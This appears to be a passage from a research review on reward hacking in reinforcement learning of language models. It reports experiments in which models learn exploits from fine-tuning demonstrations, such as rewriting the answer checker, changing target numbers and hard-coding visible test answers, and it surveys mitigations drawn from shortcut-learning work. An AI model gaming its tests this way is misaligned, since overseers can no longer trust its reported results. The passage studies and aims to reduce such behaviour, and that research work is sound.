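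No published study appears to have measured how hints affect the use of a separate loophole. The coding task with the fake test function would suit such an experiment. A researcher could add abstract hints to the problems the model never solves, leave the sentence about run_tests() unchanged, and give a control group irrelevant text of the same length. Exploitation should fall as the solve rate rises if the gap matters, but the hints should not change it if only the difficulty of the exploit matters.

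### Demonstrations that contain a few exploits

Developers commonly fine-tune a model on worked examples from a stronger one before RL. This raises the solve rate from the start, but it also makes any exploits in the examples easier for the model to find. Khalifa and colleagues measured this with their arithmetic puzzle, in which a model can earn the reward by rewriting the file that checks its answer.

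OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 solutions, and the researchers kept the 15,599 that earned the reward, as is common practice. About 1.2% of these, or roughly 190, were exploits that nobody had asked for. o4-mini sometimes cheated when it could not find an honest solution, so its examples may have taught the student models to do the same when stuck.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B had not learned to exploit through RL alone, but after fine-tuning on these examples, they reached exploit rates of 80–90% during RL and over 96% in a final test. The examples also seem to have determined which exploit the models used. The fine-tuned 7B model almost always rewrote the checker, while a 3B model that had learned to exploit through RL alone changed the target number to match a sum it could compute. Llama 3.1-8B hardly exploited at all.

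Khalifa and colleagues kept the amount of data fixed at 2,000 examples and varied the share of exploits, building sets with 5%, 10% and 20%. They trained three smaller models on each set. Exploitation began latest with the 5% set. Llama 3.2-3B reached an exploit rate of about 80% with all three sets, while Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% with the 5% set and at 45–52% with the other two.

When Llama trained on the full dataset, with about 190 exploits among 15,400 honest solutions, it exploited less than 20% of the time. With 100 exploits among 1,900 honest solutions, its exploit rate reached 80%. The number of exploits cannot explain this difference, but the ratio of exploits to honest solutions could, as the equations for RL would suggest. The extra honest practice may also have made the puzzle easier for the model. The larger dataset also involved many more updates, so the comparison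 cannot separate these explanations.

The exploitation carried over to ordinary programming problems. On HumanEval, a standard set of short exercises, Khalifa and colleagues showed the models up to three tests and hid the rest. Of the programs by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that passed the visible tests, a language-model judge classed 38% as exploits, up from 3% before any training. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the share rose from 4% to 41%. These models mostly hard-coded the visible answers, a trick absent from the puzzle, so they had learned something broader than one exploit.

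The rates were lower, at 10–14%, on harder LeetCode problems, the opposite of what the difficulty gap predicts. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that cheating is also harder on these problems. This explanation is not fully convincing, because copying three expected answers into a program takes about the same effort on any problem. The benchmarks also differ in other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence in either direction.

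Removing the exploits from the fine-tuning examples kept Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's exploit rate near zero throughout RL, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly, more than with any other remedy tested. This shows that filtering avoids teaching the model to exploit, but not that honest examples protect a model, because this one didn't learn to exploit through RL alone. A better test would fine-tune Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the two models that did, on the filtered examples.

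*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that the model's alignment improved after its developers turned cases of reward hacking into corrective training examples and added them before RL. The developers also removed leaked solutions from their environments and had an agent search for exploits until it could find no more, so the final model's behaviour does not show how much the examples contributed.

### Retraining away from easy features

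Researchers who study image classifiers have tried to make networks use a harder feature after an easy one has starved it of gradient. Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, trained two networks side by side. The loss for one of them emphasises examples it already finds easy, which makes it rely heavily on the shortcut. The other network gives each example the weight

$$W=\frac{\ell_B}{\ell_B+\ell_D},$$

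where $\ell_B$ is the loss of the shortcut-reliant network and $\ell_D$ is its own. A waterbird photographed on land might have losses of 4 and 1, and so a weight of 0.8. On digits whose colour matched the label in 99.5% of training images, this raised accuracy from about 35% to 63% on a test where colour was no help.

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, used a simpler procedure. They trained an ordinary network briefly, collected the training examples it got wrong, and trained a second network with those examples counted many times. In the photographs of waterbirds and land birds, the lowest accuracy for any combination of bird and background rose from 72.6% to 86.7%.

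The *feature sieve* of Tiwari and Shenoy (2023) attaches a small extra network to an early layer and trains it to predict the label. It then alters the early layers until the extra network can do no better than guess. This removes the easily extracted features from those layers, so the rest of the network has to learn others. Tiwari and Shenoy report a relative gain of 11.4% on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that ordinary classifiers get wrong.

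In *last-layer retraining*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) keep all of a trained network except its final layer, which they refit on a small dataset where every combination of bird and background is equally common. Accuracy reached about 93% even on the combination where it was lowest, so the original network had learned the birds' appearance but made too little use of it. Retraining the last layer could not work if the easy feature had kept the network from learning the harder one at all, as seems to have happened with the slab features of Shah and colleagues.

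Later comparisons reduced the apparent lead of the specialised methods. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, matched these methods by balancing the training data. They also found that shortcut labels matter most when choosing between trained models. Methods that train without these labels often still use them to make that choice. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) refitted the last layer of networks trained in different ways and found that ordinary training had produced features about as good as those from the specialised methods.

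| Method | Shortcut labels needed in training | What a version for agents would need |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from Failure | None | Tasks on which the exploit earns no reward |
| Just Train Twice | None | Tasks on which the exploit earns no reward |
| Feature sieve | None | A layer that reveals the exploit but not the intended solution |
| Last-layer retraining | A small balanced set | A small set of tasks with a trusted reward |

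Learning from Failure and Just Train Twice depend on training examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. An exploit that always earns full reward leaves no such examples to emphasise. A developer would have to add tasks without the loophole, and could then choose what to train on next based on which tasks an exploiting model fails.

The feature sieve avoids this problem because it suppresses easy features whether or not they ever fail. But on many tasks the easy features are also the right ones, and the sieve suppresses those too.

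Last-layer retraining is probably the simplest method to adapt. It would become a short final stage of RL with a reliable reward. Beigi, Jin and Huang tried something close to this when they switched an exploiting model to a full set of tests. Exploitation almost stopped, but soon returned once they restored the faulty tests. This kind of retraining may change which behaviour the model uses without making the exploit any harder to find.

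Two RL methods try to limit exploitation without labelling any exploit. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, found that the main direction of the weight updates shifts much more in runs that end in exploitation than in clean ones. They restricted each update to directions from a clean reference, which delayed exploitation in maths training. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) tested a penalty called PPR on a coding task with the fake-test loophole. Without PPR, the model exploited the loophole while giving a wrong solution in 49.8% of responses under the training prompt. PPR suppressed this and kept the accuracy gains. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model also reduced exploitation, but accuracy stayed within three points of the untrained model's.

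Neither result shows that the difficulty gap narrowed. Both methods restrict how the model can change, which might slow its learning of the exploit more than its learning of the intended solution, or might directly block a habit of cheating. Researchers could test whether the gap narrowed by training a model with one of these methods in an environment without a loophole, then adding the loophole and removing the restriction. If the model had become better at the task, it should still exploit the loophole less than an untrained model would. If the restriction had only suppressed the exploit, exploitation should start about as soon as usual.
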